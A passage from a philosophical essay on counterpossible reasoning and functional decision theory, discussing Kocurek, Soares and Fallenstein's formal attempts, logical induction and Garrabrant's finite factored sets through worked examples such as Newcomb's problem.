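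Kocurek thinks this is enough for most people, who don't know what their algorithm is. The decider needs the impossible supposition only if she is certain that she would use the same function even if its output were different. That assumption is strong, and it conflicts with Nolan's principle that every possible world is nearer to ours than any impossible one, because a world where she uses another function is possible. Kocurek allows that the assumption may suit artificial agents that can read their own source code, the kind of agent the theory's designers had in mind from the start.

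The possible supposition gives the usual answers in the three problems he tests it on, which include Newcomb's problem. I doubt that it works for copies. If a decider has an exact copy in another room, her using a different algorithm would change only her own act and not the copy's algorithm, so she should defect, as she would with an inner-state node. Yudkowsky and Soares anticipate a similar difficulty even with a predictor. If the predictor reasons about the decider's actual function, she must imagine both that she uses a different function and that the predictor reasons as if her actual function behaved like the different one. The second step again supposes something impossible.

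Kocurek replies to the worry about probabilities for cases where the impossible supposition cannot be avoided. A theorist describing an agent's beliefs uses words such as "not" and "and" in their classical sense, while the agent may use them differently under an impossible supposition. The probabilities can obey the standard axioms in the theorist's language even if the agent's own sentences seem to contradict one another. We can then understand counterpossibles as shifts in meaning. To suppose that 678 × 987 is 669168, we consider interpretations that make the sentence true and see what else is true on them. This answers the charge of incoherence, but there are very many interpretations, and Kocurek acknowledges that context has to determine which are reasonable and that the problem "lingers".

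### Two formal attempts

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) examines two ways to make an updateless decision theory precise. A companion paper, *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, presents both as attempts to reason from impossible suppositions.

The first uses a graph with a node for the agent's algorithm, as functional decision theory later did. Suppose its opponent in a prisoner's dilemma copies its choice 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. The players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other 0. In the right graph, arrows run to the opponent's act from the algorithm node and from a random variable. The expected payoffs are then

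- cooperate: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6
- defect: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

The calculation is easy once someone has drawn the graph, but Soares and Fallenstein did not know how to generate such a graph from a detailed physical description of the world. Even a method for finding exact copies of the agent would miss this opponent and anyone else who relies on a rough model of the agent without mentioning its algorithm.

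The second attempt replaces the graph with a proof search like the one Slepnev's agent uses, but tries the possible outcomes from best to worst. In one example, a blackmailer has stolen the source code of a wealthy trading program. The blackmailer can release a computer virus that would cost both sides $150 million unless the program pays $100 million, but releases it only if the blackmailer can tell from the code that the program would pay. The search starts with the best outcome, losing nothing, and finds a proof that refusing leads to it but none that paying does. It therefore recommends refusing, whereas a causal decider would pay once the virus was released.

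This search improves on the graph because it finds every provable copy of the agent without a list, but Soares and Fallenstein show that it fails when it evaluates a program other than itself. Suppose a program always chooses "Low" from a menu of "High", "Medium" and "Low", which are worth 3, 2 and 1. One can prove in arithmetic that the program doesn't choose "Medium". Since a false premise implies anything, one can also prove that if it chose "Medium", it would get 3. If the search tests "Medium" first, it wrongly recommends "Medium". An agent that evaluates itself avoids this problem because it would act on the proof and make it false, but that reason doesn't apply to other programs. It is also unclear whether a program that can only return "Low" has options at all, and Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent.

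A game from Slepnev exposes another weakness. A human and a proof-based agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player wins the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. The human has heard that the agent is an excellent predictor, so he writes 9, confident that it will foresee this and write 1. The agent does foresee it, and writes 1. Like Drescher's chooser who simulates the predictor, the agent holds fixed what it has already worked out, so its greater ability to predict costs it money.

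Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a theory for uncertain environments would have to condition on false statements about the agent's output. They ask "Which laws of logic, precisely, are violated" by such a statement, and are not sure the question has an answer. They hope that a better theory of logical uncertainty would help.

### Prices for unproved sentences

Two years later, Garrabrant, Soares and three colleagues provided such a theory, called logical induction. It treats the probability of a mathematical sentence as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence is true. Traders buy and sell these tickets while a slow process proves more and more theorems. The prices count as reasonable if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A sentence such as "S outputs 2" can keep a price above zero until a proof or some pattern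 reveals that it is false, and explosion causes no problem until then.

Ratios of these prices also give conditional probabilities. These are well defined while the output's price is above zero, but traders may have no incentive to make them accurate.

Suppose an agent can take $5 or a sealed prize. The prize is $10, though nobody can prove this in time. In a market, a ticket that pays $1 if the agent takes the prize costs 1 cent, and a ticket that pays $1 if the agent takes the prize and gets nothing costs 0.9 cents. These prices imply a 90% chance that the prize is worthless if the agent takes it, so the agent takes the $5. A trader who knows better can sell one ticket of the second kind and use the 0.9 cents to buy nine-tenths of a ticket of the first kind. She would make 90 cents if the agent took the prize. Because it takes the $5, both tickets are worthless and she makes nothing, so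 the mistake can persist.

Making the agent take the prize occasionally at random would reward the trader, but random choices cause other problems when the agent has copies. Conditioning also still wrongly changes facts that are only correlated with the output, such as Drescher's digit. Logical induction gives a good account of what an agent may believe before it finishes calculating, but it was not designed to distinguish what the agent's output controls from what it is only evidence for.

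### An order without a hand-drawn graph

Garrabrant's later work on finite factored sets (2021) addresses that distinction more directly. In a finite factored set, a unique combination of independent factors identifies each possible state, as a column and a row identify a square on a chessboard. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. One variable comes before another if its history is included in the other's.

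Suppose the inspector thinks the product is 669186 with probability 70%, and the calculator has a 10% chance of showing the wrong candidate:

| | Screen shows 669186 | Screen shows 669168 |
|---|---|---|
| Product is 669186 | 63% | 7% |
| Product is 669168 | 3% | 27% |

Pearl's methods cannot determine which way the arrow runs from these two variables alone, since the two are simply correlated. Garrabrant's method also considers variables defined from them, such as whether the screen matches the product. The probability of a match is 90% whatever the product is, but it is 63/66 (about 95%) if the screen shows 669186 and 27/34 (about 79%) if it shows 669168. So matching is independent of the product but not of the screen. This implies that the product comes before the screen, because the product and the match are separate factors and the screen depends on both.

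The result is encouraging because it recovers an arrow that Yudkowsky drew by hand. In Drescher's case, the same reasoning would usually place the box after both the simulation and the digit, provided we use the chooser's probabilities from before she looked. However, the independence comes from the inspector's belief that faults are unrelated to the right answer. The method shows the order her beliefs imply, but it cannot correct those beliefs if they are wrong.

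It also gives a clear meaning to some suppositions. If the product is a factor, we can change it, hold every other factor fixed, and get a new state in which the screen shows 669168. If we suppose that the screen had been different, we have to choose between changing the product and introducing a fault. A decider's output resembles the screen in this respect, because her beliefs and desires determine it. Treating the output as a separate factor would remove the ambiguity, but that is the same surgery as before.

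Garrabrant hopes to resolve this by distinguishing levels of detail. In Newcomb's problem, he wants an abstract version of the act to come before the predictor fills the box, and the detailed physical act to come after. Ordinary causal graphs represent this order badly because the abstract act is a function of the detailed one, so the natural arrow runs from detailed to abstract. One could add a second abstract node earlier in the graph, but nothing would prevent someone from swapping the two. A commenter replied that the two nodes play different roles, or that one could give both a common logical cause.

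Finite factored sets handle this better, because any factors that determine the detailed act also determine the abstract one, so the abstract act never comes after the detailed one. But this orders only the two versions of the act and doesn't show that the abstract act comes before the box. Garrabrant says that we don't understand where such a logical order comes from or how to learn it.

### Evidence about what never happens

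Nobody can observe what follows from an output that a program does not give. Engineers can rewrite S to output 2 and watch what happens, but they must first decide which copies to rewrite. If they change only the chooser's copy, she gets $1,001,000. If they change the predictor's copy too, she gets $1,000, so the results differ in the same way as the two impossible worlds.

Kocurek suggests that artificial agents could learn which dependencies to use by finding out from experience which bring the best results in typical situations. This would probably produce useful habits. But an agent gets payoffs only from the outputs it actually gives, so experience cannot directly check its opinions about the outputs it didn't give. People who disagree about Newcomb's problem would also disagree about how to score the results. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* takes a similarly practical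 approach. It grants that FDT may be badly defined and proposes building well-defined variants that do what FDT was meant to do.

A formal account could still be justified by the conditions it meets. It should agree with ordinary counterfactuals whenever the supposition is possible. Its answers should stay the same when a calculation is rewritten in an equivalent form, which would rule out the graph where 678 × 988 depends on how one works it out. It should also determine, without using the payoffs, whether advice about one problem may change with advice about another. If only one account met all these conditions, and it made the prediction vary with the chooser's output, functional decision theory would have the foundation it lacks. If several met them and disagreed about the prediction, that would be good evidence that mathematics and logic don't settle the question, and that each side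 already assumes its answer to Newcomb's problem when it chooses an account.
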